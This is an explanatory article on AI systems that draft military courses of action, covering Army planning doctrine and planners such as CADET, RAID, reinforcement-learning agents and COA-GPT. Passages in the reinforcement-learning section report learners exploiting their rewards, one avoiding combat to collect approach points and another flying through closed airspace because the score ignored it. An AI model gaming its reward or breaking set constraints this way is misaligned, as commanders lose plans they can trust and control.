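# AI-generated courses of action for military commanders, and planning systems that model their own limits

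## Courses of action and how military staffs plan

A course of action (COA) is one possible plan for a military mission, specifying who does what, where, when and with what resources. Commanders choose between COAs before an operation and often again during it. Officers have traditionally drafted them by hand. AI systems can now draft them too, quickly enough to offer new ones during an operation. The commander must then decide, sometimes within minutes, whether to use one.

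*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional officer, Major Mahomes, who is on the move with a unit when the enemy begins to jam communications, well before the point on the route where anyone expected trouble. Rockets fall across the corridor ahead. The major's planning software rates the current plan as poorly suited to the mission and shows three alternative courses of action (COAs) in order of expected success. COA Alpha, a cautious attack to the north, would achieve only part of the mission, with slightly higher casualties. COA Bravo, an attack in three directions, would achieve all of it with slightly lower casualties, but a battalion far to the west, behind the jamming, probably does not have Bravo among its options. Another officer gets word through to that battalion, Bravo's expected success rate rises, and the major orders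 it.

McDowell and colleagues, several of them at the Army Research Laboratory, meant this as a far-future example, though the U.S. Air Force has already experimented with software that drafts options for human operators. The scene leaves out where the success rates come from and what a staff with two days to plan would have checked before presenting Bravo to the major.

### The commander, the staff and the intent

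A staff is the group of officers who gather information, draft and compare plans, and advise the commander. The commander decides, and stays responsible for a decision even after delegating it.

Both work from the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose of the operation and the end state the commander wants. According to the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), it is typically three to five sentences long, and leaders two levels down must be able to understand and remember it. It is short so that subordinates can remember the purpose and act on it when the plan breaks down and no new order arrives. For example, a company might have orders to seize a bridge so that a relief column can cross by dawn. If the bridge turns out to be destroyed, the captain has to know about the column to realize that the company should look for a ford.

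### The full planning process

The U.S. Army plans with a seven-step process called the military decision-making process. The governing manual, Field Manual 5-0, dates from November 2024. The 2020 staff guide draws on older manuals, but the process has been stable, and Army authors writing in 2025 and 2026 use the same steps and tests.

The process begins when the headquarters receives the mission and the commander divides up the available time. The headquarters may use about a third of it and must leave at least two-thirds to the units below, which also have to plan. If an order arrives at noon for an attack at midnight, the headquarters should issue its own order by four o'clock.

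Mission analysis comes next. The staff works out what the order from higher headquarters requires, including tasks it implies without stating, and which forces are available and what limits apply. It also sorts facts from assumptions. In one of the U.S. Army's examples, a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel, enough to maneuver for only 24 more hours. The staff should therefore request another 400,000 gallons and draw a line beyond which the brigade will not advance, in case the fuel never comes. Before any plan exists, the staff also proposes the criteria it will use to compare plans. Choosing them afterwards would make it easy to favor a plan somebody already liked.

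The staff does not develop courses of action until the third step. Planners identify the action that would directly accomplish the mission, assign forces to it, and work backwards through the actions that must come first. They compare force ratios with historical minimums: three to one for a deliberate attack, one to three for a deliberate defense, and eighteen to one for the lead element of a penetration. The Army describes such comparisons as subjective at best, since morale and the quality of leaders cannot be counted. The staff produces a sketch and a written statement, which need much more work before they become an order.

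Every course of action must then pass five tests, which the Army phrases as questions. The failing plans in the table are simple, made-up examples.

| Test | Question | A plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Can the force do it with the resources available? | A brigade is to advance 200 km on fuel for 120. |
| Acceptable | Is it worth the cost or risk? | Two battalions storm a hill that the force could bypass. |
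| Suitable | Does it solve the problem, and is it legal and ethical? | The force destroys an enemy battalion but never takes the bridge that the mission names. |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ significantly from the other options? | The "second option" is the first with two companies swapped. |
| Complete | Does it cover the critical parts from start to finish? | The force crosses a river, but nobody has the task of bringing ammunition over after it. |

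The U.S. Marine Corps applies the same five tests. The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* explicitly includes time and space, as well as resources, in feasibility. A plan that is both feasible and suitable is close to what people ordinarily mean by a valid plan, one that real forces could carry out in the time and conditions they face and that serves the intent within the law. Distinguishability concerns the set of options rather than any single plan, and staffs find ways around it. Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, describes staffs that habitually produce the one plan their commander has asked for and add two throwaways. Brender, who taught the process, objects that a real alternative is useful even if the commander rejects it, because it can become the branch plan, the prepared variant a force switches to when circumstances change.

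In the fourth step, course of action analysis, the staff war-games each remaining option against likely enemy responses. A war game can be a few leaders talking through the operation or a full computer simulation. War-gaming refines the plan and produces a list of decisions the commander should expect to face, each with its trigger. Much of what looks like quick thinking in battle is a decision prepared this way days before. In the Army's sample list, if the enemy breaks through a given line and 1st Battalion is at 60 percent of its combat power, the commander commits the reserve to that battalion's area.

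The last three steps are comparison, approval and the production of orders. The staff scores the options on the criteria from mission analysis, which are usually weighted. In Brender's example, artillery would silence enemy air defenses for sixty minutes and a deception would silence them for thirty, so artillery ranks first on duration. The commander approves an option, perhaps with changes, and the staff turns it into an order.

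Staffs do not follow all of this faithfully. The handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process* reports that trainers at the Army's combat training centers saw units lose much of their ability to plan in detail over about a decade. The U.S. Army's *Planning*, an article on preventable planning problems, describes commanders who give too little guidance and staffs that skimp on mission analysis and jump to drafting courses of action. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026) reports that in most of the large command-post exercises Army observers attend, divisions never war-game their plans, so units fight from a concept that lacks the detail needed to coordinate it. More practice seems to help. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) notes that staffs that train on the process before an exercise consistently do better in it.

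These are the impressions of trainers, whose job is to look for faults. Still, they suggest that staffs already hurry to draft options, and cut the study of the problem beforehand and the testing of the plan afterwards. Software that only drafted faster would not fill those gaps. McDowell and colleagues want software that develops and analyzes plans at the same time, which would address the missing war game if the analysis is sound.

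### Deciding while the operation is under way

Harrell estimates that a properly manned planning cell needs about two days for the full process, but Major Mahomes has perhaps ten minutes. The Army has a shorter technique for decisions during execution, called the rapid decision-making and synchronization process. *Bridging the Chasm*, a study of Army planning doctrine, dates its addition to the manuals to between 2005 and 2012, although the U.S. Army describes the underlying practice as well established and the name as newer.

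The full process seeks the best solution. The short one seeks a timely solution that works within the existing order, and it has five steps:

1. Compare the current situation with the one the order envisaged. Jamming that starts too early is a variance.
2. Determine whether the variance calls for a decision, and of what type. If a response already in the plan covers it, an execution decision is enough, and the commander may have delegated the authority to make it. If the concept of the operation has to change, that is an adjustment decision, which commanders normally keep for themselves.
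3. Develop a course of action. It may alter the concept of the operation, but it must conform to the commander's intent.
4. Refine and validate it, usually by a quick mental war game in which each staff section asks what the change does to its own area and how the enemy might react.
5. Implement it, normally through a fragmentary order, a short order that changes only part of the existing one. Commanders often give it by voice first and confirm it in writing.

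Validation in step 4 covers feasibility, suitability and acceptability. It omits distinguishability and completeness, presumably because there may be only one option and because the standing order supplies whatever the new plan leaves out. The process also largely omits comparison of options. The Army expects leaders to rely on experience and intuition here, much as experienced commanders tend to do in practice, and accepts that they may do much of the work in their heads.

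The short process depends heavily on a sound existing order and on people who know it well. Software that shows three ranked options in the middle of a fight would restore some of the comparison that the short process gives up, but would not by itself restore the checking. Unless the system also checks options reliably, Bravo still gets only the checking that the major and a few staff officers can do in their heads.

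*Bridging the Chasm* finds that units already misunderstand and misuse parts of the newer planning methods. Observers of U.S. Army corps and division exercises assume that all plans change during execution, yet they find headquarters holding rigidly to a fixed daily schedule of meetings as the battle changes.

### Tactical and operational planning

At the tactical level, units fight battles and engagements. At the operational level, commanders arrange those battles into a campaign that serves a strategic aim. Planning at the two levels differs mainly in how far ahead staffs look and how much of the problem is settled before they start.

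Companies and platoons, at the bottom of the tactical level, save time by preparing most of the plan in advance. The U.S. Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* recommends rehearsing "plays" for recurring situations, such as what 1st Platoon does when 2nd Platoon runs into the enemy. Under pressure, the leader can then name a play instead of explaining a plan.

A division, with many thousands of soldiers, cannot work that way. Harrell's example is the U.S. 9th Infantry Division, which came ashore in Normandy on June 10, 1944. It passed through the lines of another division on June 14, seized bridgeheads across the Douve River on June 16 and reached the far coast of the peninsula by June 18. Then it turned its front ninety degrees and attacked toward the port of Cherbourg on June 19. Its staff had to plan each fight while the previous one was still going on.

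Modern divisions split that work among three groups of planners. One controls the current fight, another prepares for the next, and a third plans further ahead. Plans become more detailed as the fight approaches, going from a day-by-day outline to blocks of two to four hours. Some decisions still have to be made early, because targeting planners need to request support such as air strikes 72 to 96 hours ahead.

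At the operational level, the questions in 1944 were why the Allies should take Cherbourg and what they should do once they held a port. Problems of this kind are often not clearly defined. For these the Army has a separate method, called design, in which planners describe the present situation and the desired one and settle on a broad approach before anyone drafts a course of action.

Saving a platoon leader two minutes is therefore a different problem from cutting a division's planning time from two days to two hours, and a mistake in the second case may stay hidden for days.

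### Three kinds of AI

Major Mahomes's software is a decision-support system, which provides information and recommendations while a person makes the decision. Three kinds of AI can generate the options in such a system.

Search over a model starts from a formal description of the battle. Programmers specify the possible situations, the actions open to each unit, the effect of each action, and a score for outcomes. The program tries out sequences of actions in this model and keeps the ones that score best. The number of sequences grows very fast. Ten units with five moves each have almost ten million joint moves in one turn and about 95 trillion combinations over two turns, so a practical program needs ways to ignore most of them. The plans follow the rules of the model even where the model is wrong, so a plan can send units down a road that has washed away if the model still includes it.

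In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. It receives a numerical reward for the result of each action and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. After many simulated battles, it has a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. Most of the computing happens before the operation, so the trained policy can respond almost at once. The policy tends to do poorly in situations unlike those in training, or when the rewards fail to capture what the commander wants.

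A language model is an AI system that learns to produce text by predicting what comes next in a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. Given an order, a list of units and a description of the terrain, it can draft a course of action in the format a staff uses, and it can revise the draft when an officer objects in plain language. No one has to build a model of the battle first. However, generating text this way does not guarantee that the plan fits the real forces and ground. A language model may hallucinate, which means stating false content as fact, such as including a bridge that is not on the map or a battalion that belongs to someone else. Developers can reduce this risk by combining methods, for instance by having a language model write the plan and a simulator test it.

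The major faces the same difficulty whichever method produced Alpha and Bravo, and it raises three questions. How does a system generate its options, and how often are they valid? How do people judge, within minutes, a plan they did not make? What should a system's model of its own functions and limits include, so that the expected success rate it displays is worth acting on?

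## Generating options by searching a model of the battle

A search requires a formal description of the possible situations (states), the actions each unit can take, the effects of those actions and a score for outcomes. The description must also include constraints, which rule out plans that break a limit, and an opponent who responds, because the result of an attack depends on how the enemy reacts.

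### Four aircraft and three airfields

A made-up example without an enemy shows how these parts fit together. Four aircraft are in the air when their home base closes. Field X is 30 minutes away and has room for two, field Y is 50 minutes away and has room for one, and field Z is 80 minutes away and has room for two. Every aircraft must land with at least ten minutes of fuel left.

| Aircraft | Fuel (minutes) | Fuel less reserve | Fields within reach |
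|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | X |
| B | 55 | 45 | X |
| C | 70 | 60 | X, Y |
| D | 90 | 80 | X, Y, Z |

The state is the fuel in each aircraft and the free places at each field. The only action is to send an aircraft to a field, and the model subtracts the flying time from the fuel. Four aircraft with three possible destinations each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 assignments. A program could test them all, but it saves work by applying the fuel constraint first. A and B can reach one field each, C two and D three, which leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 assignments. A and B take both places at X, so C has to go to Y, which leaves only Z for D. If more than one assignment had worked, the program would need a score, such as the least total flying time, to choose between them.

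The order of decisions matters too. A program that started with C and D and sent each to its nearest field would fill X and leave A and B with nowhere to land. It would then have to backtrack, undoing an earlier choice and trying another.

If Y closes, none of the 16 remaining assignments works, because A, B and C can each reach only X, which has two places. The planner should report that no valid plan exists and identify the number of places at X as the constraint to relax. With a third place, A, B and C could land there and D could still go to Z. Giving up the fuel reserve would not help, since C has 70 minutes of fuel and Z is 80 minutes away. With this report, the officer in charge knows to call X and ask about parking. A program that always returned its best-scoring plan, valid or not, might send three aircraft to X without a warning.

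### Planning against a clock

Planning during an operation adds a deadline. Suppose the four aircraft circle while the program works. Aircraft A can reach X with exactly ten minutes in reserve, so a one-minute delay would invalidate the only valid plan. The computing, the commander's decision and the sending of orders must all finish before the deadline.

The planner also needs a look-ahead period, which is how far into the future it works out consequences. If the period is too short, a plan may look safe for half an hour but leave a unit without fuel after an hour. With a longer period, there are many more possible sequences, and the results depend more on guesses about the enemy. The data also change while the planner runs. If it takes five minutes, its answer is based on data at least five minutes old, so it should check that answer against the latest reports before displaying it.

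When the data change, the planner can repair the existing plan or replace it. Repair changes as few orders as possible, so it is quicker to compute and disrupts fewer units that are already moving. However, it can miss solutions that require changing more orders. Suppose X had three places and the plan had sent A, B and D there and C to Y. If Y closed, a planner that could change only C's orders would find no place for it. A planner that started again would move D to Z and give its place at X to C. The Army's rapid process is closer to repair, since the new course of action has to work within the existing order.

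Real battles have too many combinations to test one by one. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, describe a search program that the Swedish Defence Research Agency built for use during a ground battle. The program distributes up to 16 platoons among 14 areas in the path of an advancing enemy battalion. Ten platoons can be placed in about 290 billion ways (14¹⁰). The program starts with 256 placements spread evenly over the possibilities and simulates the battle for each. It then makes new placements from good ones by moving one platoon, usually to a nearby area, or by combining two placements. After each simulation, it drops the worst placement from the pool.

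With ten platoons, the search settles after about 4,500 placements, which takes an average of 456 seconds on twelve processor cores. That would use up most of Major Mahomes's ten minutes. But the program keeps the best placement found so far and can show it whenever the commander runs out of time. Computer scientists call this an anytime algorithm. One of the billions of untested placements may still be better.

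The best of the thousands of tested placements tend to be nearly identical. Schubert and colleagues therefore group similar placements and show the best of each group, which helps meet the Army's requirement that options be distinguishable. In one run with seven platoons, only two of the 51 groups contained a placement that stopped the enemy, so a commander who insisted on three different options would have received at least one that failed to stop the enemy.

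The study shows that such a search can be fast enough for some battles. It provides less evidence about whether the placements are good, because the simulated enemy platoons follow fixed routes however the fighting goes, and the model leaves out terrain and weather.

### CADET and the action-reaction-counteraction method

Two American projects of the 1990s and 2000s faced the same problems with much slower computers. They produced some of the few direct comparisons between planning software and human staffs.

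The first was CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, described in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016). A person supplied the strategy as a sketch and statement with 2 to 20 high-level tasks, such as seizing an objective. CADET expanded these into as many as 500 detailed actions, with times, routes, supplies and expected losses, in about 20 seconds on a laptop. It therefore did the job of the war game, the fourth step of the Army's process.

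The program added 10 to 20 actions at a time, starting with the most important and most constrained. Before adding more, it scheduled them, found routes, and estimated losses and fuel use. These calculations depend on each other. For example, a unit that reaches a crossroads ten minutes after the enemy has a different task from one that gets there first, and it may need another route.

CADET accounted for the enemy through action-reaction-counteraction, a method that staffs also use. Suppose the plan has a battalion pass through a friendly unit's lines to attack, which exposes both units to artillery. A stored rule makes the program check for enemy guns within range and, if there are any, add a bombardment to the plan as the likely reaction. Further rules then add a counteraction, in which scouts locate the guns and friendly artillery fires on them. CADET assigned units, time and ammunition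 to all of this, so the friendly guns would be ready before the enemy fired. The chain always stopped after the counteraction. The developers found that going further added detail without making the plan more useful, because it was too uncertain whether the earlier moves would happen.

This involved very little search, because CADET did not compare alternative moves at each point and almost never backtracked. When a plan broke a constraint, it finished the plan anyway and highlighted the problem. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) gives the example of overcommitted resources, which CADET marked as questionable. In the aircraft example, it might have sent A, B and C to X and flagged the missing place. The developers preferred this because officers often knew a way around the problem or were willing to accept the risk, and could judge better when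 they saw the whole plan.

With this shortcut, much of the plan could be devoted to an enemy reaction that never comes, because an intelligent enemy might avoid a reaction that invites a heavy counterblow. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) calls CADET's apparent anticipation of the enemy "largely an illusion". The program worked backwards from events in the human's sketch and could not reason about deception.

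In the early 2000s the developers tested CADET against human staffs. They took five scenarios of brigade attacks from Army exercises and the planning tables that the staffs had written by hand. CADET planned the same operations, and a retired officer edited its tables, changing no more than 2 or 3 percent of the entries. The developers then made two versions of every table, one that looked human-made and one that looked computer-made, and added spelling mistakes to some of CADET's. Nine officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four tables without knowing whether CADET or a human staff had produced them.

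On a ten-point scale, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4. CADET won two scenarios, lost two and drew one. Each CADET plan took about 20 minutes of human work and less than two minutes of computing. The developers estimated that each human plan took 16 person-hours, roughly forty times as long.

The 16-hour figure was recalled from similar exercises rather than measured, and CADET's time leaves out entering the sketch, but the difference is so large that these errors hardly matter. The finding that the plans were equally good is less certain. Nine judges graded four plans each, for a total of 36 gradings with a standard deviation of about 2. With roughly 18 gradings on each side, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.3 points, so CADET could have been a full point worse or better. The judges also graded the plans only as documents. No one tested them, even in a simulator,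 and a person supplied the strategy in every plan.

Kott and colleagues also describe a more realistic trial at Fort Leavenworth with two teams of eight officers, one of which had CADET and other aids. That team finished much faster, with work of comparable quality. In their experiments, the developers were surprised that officers had trouble reading the planning tables CADET produced, even though the officers used the same format themselves. The developers suspected that such a table is good shorthand for one's own thinking but a poor way to explain it to someone else.

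### RAID and the prediction of enemy moves

DARPA, the U.S. military's advanced research agency, started RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) in the fall of 2004, partly to overcome CADET's shortcomings. During a battle in a city, RAID predicted what the enemy would do next and suggested countermoves.

*Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations* (Kott and Ownby, 2005) outlines the search. The program takes one goal and one unit, such as a team assigned to capture a building, and constructs several sequences of moves that would achieve the goal. It then constructs enemy moves that could stop them and responses to those enemy moves. It groups the sequences into clusters and repeats the process for other goals and units. The final search covers combinations of clusters, which are far fewer than combinations of individual moves. The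 developers estimated that the battles in the 2005 tests had 10 to the power of 10,700 possibilities. Other parts of the system estimated the morale and aims of enemy teams from their behavior and tried to detect feints.

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments from 2005. In each game, a human commander led 18 small infantry teams and five armored vehicles in a simulated city against 20 enemy teams controlled by experienced human players. A game took about two hours. The commander played every scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experts. The enemy players did not know which they were facing. Every 15 minutes, the game stopped and the commander received new predictions and recommendations for the next 30 minutes. RAID took an average of two minutes, and at most five, to calculate them.

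Each game's score combined mission progress, enemy losses, friendly losses and harm to civilians or buildings. RAID won 11 of the 18 pairs. In the second experiment's nine pairs, games with RAID averaged 75.5 points and games with the staff averaged 72.3.

This is weak evidence that RAID was better. The developers give the statistical significance of the second result as 81 percent, while researchers usually require 95. If RAID and the staff were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large in about one experiment out of five. A coin tossed 18 times comes up heads at least 11 times in about 24 percent of cases. The first experiment looks somewhat stronger. Slides by Kott and Ownby list its nine pairs. RAID won six, and its average margin over all nine was 2.8 points, with a significance of 92.6 percent, but most of that margin comes from two pairs.

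The safer conclusion is that RAID roughly matched a staff of four experts, which was the program's target. A commander at this level would not normally have such a staff, so even matching one would have been useful. RAID was clearly better at predicting where enemy teams would be, with an average error about half that of the staff.

The conditions favored software, though. Both sides always had correct data on the position, strength and movement of every unit. The developers compared this to chess, and planned to reduce the initial information about the enemy to about a quarter in the next phase, which would have been a much harder test. Commanders also had to follow RAID's recommendations in general and could deviate only as needed to carry them out. The games therefore tested RAID's advice, but not whether a commander can tell good advice from bad or what happens when one wrongly rejects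 a good plan. Finally, the battle stopped during the pauses, and the first phase ran slower than real time.

### Learning to plan in a simulator

Reinforcement learning gives fast answers during an operation only if training is finished beforehand. If every mission has new terrain, a new enemy and a new task, the training may have to fit into the planning time.

Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, tested this at the U.S. Army Cyber Institute. The program had to learn how a squad of about ten soldiers should destroy an enemy squad in a simulated training village. It had six hours, about the time small units have for planning, and a desktop computer of the kind a unit might own. The simulator ran at 50 times normal speed. Corbett tried five versions of the training, which all finished within the limit, in 2.6 to 3.8 hours, but none produced a squad that could accomplish the mission.

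Corbett attributes this to the program settling too early on mediocre routes. The rewards may also have contributed. The program earned 0.002 points for each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy, and an episode could last 5,000 steps. Approaching could therefore earn up to 10 points, slightly more than the 9.5 for killing ten enemy soldiers, and victory ended the episode, so the program could earn no more points for approaching. In the three versions with the highest average rewards, the squad killed no enemy soldiers and lost none of its own.

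Corbett proposes that the program start from the leader's own plan, instead of random movements, and improve it. This seems sensible but is still untested. In *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods*, Harradon, Golan and colleagues (2024) instead made the problem smaller by building military knowledge into the learner, so that it had fewer actions to consider. They also used a surrogate model, an approximation of the simulator that ran about 10,000 times faster than real time. A surrogate saves training time but adds its own errors to those of the simulator.

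A program can also train on a family of missions in advance. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, did this for air strikes in a commercial war-game simulator. Their program chooses routes, weapons, decoys, the timing of attacks on air defenses, and the condition for continuing to the target. There are 8,640 combinations, including standing down. A mission breaks the rules if fewer than 90 percent of the crewed aircraft survive (in practice, if even one is lost), if one lands with less than 15 percent of its fuel, or if one enters closed airspace.

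The researchers trained seven kinds of learner on 8,000 simulated missions each and tested them on new layouts of the same five scenarios. A learner without constraints earned the highest score but broke a rule in 1,325 of 3,000 test missions, or 44 percent. In 1,000 of these 1,325 missions, it flew through closed airspace. The score included no penalty for this, and the forbidden routes scored slightly higher than the permitted ones the learners found.

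Some learners had to keep violations below 5 percent on average across scenarios, but the average hid bad cases. One learner broke a rule in 39 of 200 missions in one scenario and never in the other four. Its average was 3.9 percent, but a commander facing that one scenario would have had an almost 20 percent risk of a violation.

The researchers' own method was stricter. Five models estimated the risk of each plan from earlier missions, and the learner could choose a plan only if the highest of the five estimates was low enough. It could always stand down instead. It was the only learner whose measured violation rate stayed within 5 percent in every scenario and every training run.

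A commander who reads "no acceptable option" on the screen needs to know whether no valid plan exists or the program failed to find one. In the aircraft example, the program can prove that no valid plan exists because it can check all 16 assignments. A learner that stands down may have failed to find a plan. In two of the five scenarios, most training runs with constraints ended with little more than the reward for standing down, although the unconstrained learner had found safe and effective plans in both. Caution also makes it harder to collect evidence. It takes at least 59 trials without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that a plan breaks the rules no more than 5 percent of the time, and a cautious learner may never run them.

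### When the model is wrong

In the aircraft example, a headwind might add four minutes to the flight to X. However long it ran, a program whose model leaves out wind would still find its one valid assignment and report that A lands with ten minutes of fuel, when A would have only six.

Searching harder can even make matters worse, because a search tends to select plans that look better than they are because of errors in the model. Suppose that 1,000 plans would each succeed 60 percent of the time, and that the model's estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The top-ranked plan will typically have an estimated success rate of about 92 percent, although its true rate is still 60 percent. Major Mahomes sees three plans ranked by expected success. If the software picked them from thousands of candidates, the displayed rates are probably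 too high unless someone has corrected for the selection.

Simulators also leave out things that matter to soldiers. In Corbett's simulated village, soldiers could not enter buildings or take cover in them, and they could not call for artillery. A plan that worked there might still give a useful estimate of walking times and the distances at which shooting would start, but it would be a poor guide to which street to use.

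The enemy is probably the hardest part to model. A plan may do well against an opponent who follows a script and fail against one who adapts. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to deal with this using a hybrid planner. Like the planner COA-GPT, it drafts plans with language models. One agent explores routes, another assesses the situation and a third writes the plan. A rule-based check then looks for violations of hard constraints, such as weapon range or ammunition supply, and can send part of the work back. Finally, a simulator plays out the plan several times against an opponent that predicts where the most important units are going and moves its defenses accordingly.

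In their experiments, the hybrid improved mission success by 19.4 percent and reduced the cost of operations by 41.7 percent compared with a language model that wrote the whole plan in one step. The adaptive opponent suppressed the attacking forces 31.8 percent more on average than a traditional rule-based opponent, and it exposed weaknesses that had not appeared against the rule-based one.

These results are a good argument for testing plans against an enemy who reacts, but they all come from one simulator, which both tested the plans and ran the opponent. If the simulator understates a missile's range, a plan can pass every test and still send aircraft within reach of the real missile.

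## Generating options with language models

A language model works from the documents a staff already has, so it can use facts that a search program has no way to represent. If aircraft D in the airfield example had an injured crew member on board, an officer could type that in, and the model could look for a field near a hospital. A search program could not account for the injury until a programmer added it to the program.

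Because a language model gives no guarantee that its plan will respect limits such as fuel, developers can put it in a loop with other software and with people:

1. Software gathers the mission, the commander's guidance, data on friendly and enemy forces, and some doctrine, which is an army's written guidance on how to fight. It combines them into a prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes, along with instructions about what to produce.
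2. The model drafts a plan in a fixed format with labeled fields, such as unit, task, place and time, so that other programs can read it.
3. An ordinary program, the checker, tests the fields against written rules.
4. A simulator plays out the plan, or an officer reads it and comments.
5. Software adds the errors, simulation results or comments to the prompt, and the model writes a new draft. The loop ends when the plan passes and the officer is satisfied, or when time runs out.

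In the airfield example, the model might first send A, B and C to X and D to Z. The checker would report that the plan uses three places at X, which has only two. With that report in its prompt, the model would probably move C to Y, which gives the only valid plan. The model does not change during the loop, so its second draft is better only because the prompt now includes the first draft and a description of the mistake.

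### COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a planner built at the Army Research Laboratory on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. Today's models are far more capable, so the experiment is now mainly useful for showing how the method works and how to test it.

The scenario, Operation TigerClaw, takes place in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. A task force of 16 units, mostly tanks, has to cross a river from west to east, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The enemy units guard the three main crossings from fixed positions, except for one aviation unit that patrols a set route.

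The prompt stated the mission in one sentence and described the terrain in three, including the coordinates of four bridges. It listed every unit on both sides with its identification number, type and exact position. The few sentences of doctrine named six forms of maneuver, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones but didn't explain how to carry out any of them, so the model must have relied mostly on what it had learned about tactics in training. A second version, using a model that could also process images, received a satellite picture with the forces marked on it.

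The model had to return a name for the plan, a short overview and one command for each friendly unit. It could order a unit either to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The overview had to explain why the plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the Army's five tests. The researchers addressed the fifth, completeness, by requiring a command for every friendly unit.

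A language model can write a convincing explanation of why a plan is feasible even if the plan sends tanks across a missing bridge, so asking for an explanation doesn't test the plan. Goecks and Waytowich describe no separate checker, and their own prompt shows why one would help. In the sample plan they gave the model to imitate, the line for an aviation unit contains a command with an infantry unit's identification number, though this may have done no harm. A program that compared the two numbers would have caught the error, which a person skimming ten-digit numbers would probably miss.

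The software turned each draft into a map with arrows and a short summary for a person to read. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave every plan the same two comments. They first asked for both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy aviation. Then they asked for the reconnaissance unit alone to hold the northern bridge, and for the remaining ground units to split into two groups and advance on the two enemy artillery units. The simulation ran only after a person approved the plan, so the model never revised a plan in response to simulated results.

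A draft took seconds, and a final plan took a few minutes, including the comments. The strongest of the earlier reinforcement learning programs had to train on 112,000 simulated battles, and would need more training if the forces or the terrain changed.

Each plan earned 10 points for every unit that crossed a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed, with 10 deducted for every friendly unit lost and every retreat back over a bridge. Even without comments, the text version had a higher average score than all the reinforcement learning programs. The version with images scored about the same as those programs at first and higher after one comment. The best version scored within 3.4 percent of a human expert who had played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard.

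COA-GPT did worse on friendly losses. Even after both comments, it lost more units than the reinforcement learning programs, and the human expert lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because COA-GPT gave each unit a single command for the whole battle, while the expert and the other programs could keep giving new ones. This is plausible, and they could have tested it by letting COA-GPT replan during the battle. The experiments included no replanning, although they present quick replanning during a mission as one of the system's main strengths.

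The scores for each version also come from only five different plans. The researchers ran 50 simulations of each version, but the game plays out almost the same way each time. The gains from the comments are hard to interpret because the second comment contains much of a battle plan. The result shows that the model could follow an officer's instructions, which is useful, but the tactical idea came from the researchers.

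### Gallitelli's criticism

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) compares COA-GPT's scoring to the body counts of the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, then the U.S. Secretary of Defense, wanted numbers that showed progress, and the number of enemy dead became the main one. Units exaggerated it to please their superiors, and it was a poor indicator of the enemy's will to continue. According to a later history that Gallitelli cites, only 2 percent of American commanders thought it was an effective measure.

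Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, sees the same mistake in a planner that counts destroyed units. The count leaves out civilians, morale and political effects, and could favor a bloody frontal attack over a maneuver that avoids most of the fighting. The simulated battle also has no fog of war, since the planner knows where every unit is, and no friction, Clausewitz's term for the small things that go wrong in war. Gallitelli therefore warns that such a planner might overfit, producing plans that are perfect for the simulator but would fail on a real battlefield.

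The scoring deserves this criticism. A plan in which all 16 friendly units crossed the river, destroyed all 17 enemy units and were then lost would earn 160 + 170 − 160 = 170 points, more than the 160 for a plan in which all 16 crossed without a fight and survived. The scoring as described also gives no points for seizing the objective, so a plan could score well without accomplishing its mission.

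But Goecks and Waytowich used the score only to measure the plans. They did not train the language model on it or mention it in the prompt, so the model could not overfit to it. The warning applies more to the reinforcement learning programs, which were trained over thousands of battles in the same scenario. The Army could keep the planner and replace the score with a better one or with a panel of officers.

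The objection about the fog of war is harder to answer. An officer could write in the prompt that the enemy artillery was last seen two hours ago and has probably moved. A search program would need a new model of the situation to use that information. But the experiments do not show whether a language model would use it well, and Goecks and Waytowich leave a more realistic enemy to future work.

Gallitelli does not want armies to give up such tools. A staff usually has time for two or three options, while COA-GPT could draft dozens. Including doctrine in the prompt could keep their quality steady when planners are tired or inexperienced. The extra options help only if they work and really differ, which the 2024 experiments did not measure.

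The Army has continued the project. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) reports that COA-GPT was part of the Army's largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Leaders can now draw on a shared map to show the system what they want, and researchers can swap in a newer language model without rebuilding the rest. The program manager, Amar Marathe, considers conveying intent to machines a major difficulty when soldiers and systems are spread out. The laboratory still calls COA-GPT a testbed, and its announcement includes no measurements of the plans.

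### Research outside the United States

In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a system that covers the whole planning process and uses a different kind of AI for each step. Park works at South Korea's defense ministry and Kim at the country's defense research agency.

The system starts with mission analysis. A language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the tasks, the purpose, the limits and the desired end state. It also infers tasks the order doesn't state. For example, a unit ordered to secure a hill may first have to secure the road to it.

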